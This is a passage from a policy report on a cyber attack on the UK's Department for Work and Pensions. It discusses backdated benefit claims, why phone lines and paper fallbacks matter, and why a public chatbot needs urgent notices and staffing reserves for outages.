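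Jobcentres and telephone lines stayed open. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* explains that most people could ask the department to backdate a claim to the day they first tried to make it. Claims for PIP, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance couldn't be backdated this way, but people could still make them by phone. Without the phone lines, someone newly disabled could have lost money for every day the website was down. The department also promised not to penalise people who missed a requirement because of the attack.

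A chatbot would have been little use here. GOV.UK Chat belongs to a different department and might well have stayed online, but if nobody had updated its sources, it could have kept sending people to online forms that didn't open. Staff therefore need a way to put an urgent notice above a public chatbot's answers within minutes.

Telephone help may also be unavailable during a cyber-attack. The DWP's staff got their internal systems back only on the Friday, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), so call centres can depend on the same computers as the website. Staff need a paper form to record each claim and its date when those computers are down. The Universal Credit helpline normally opens only from Monday to Friday, so an attack on a Friday night would leave claimants without it over the weekend.

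Capacity matters as much as opening hours. If a chatbot took over half of the helplines' 100,000 or so daily calls and the government cut its telephone staff to match, an outage would send 50,000 extra calls a day to the remaining staff, who would already be busy. Over six days, 300,000 calls could go unanswered. During the attack, the DWP had extra staff available to help with missing payments. A department can still save money with a chatbot, but it should keep enough people in other jobs who are trained to answer the phones and can start the morning after an outage.
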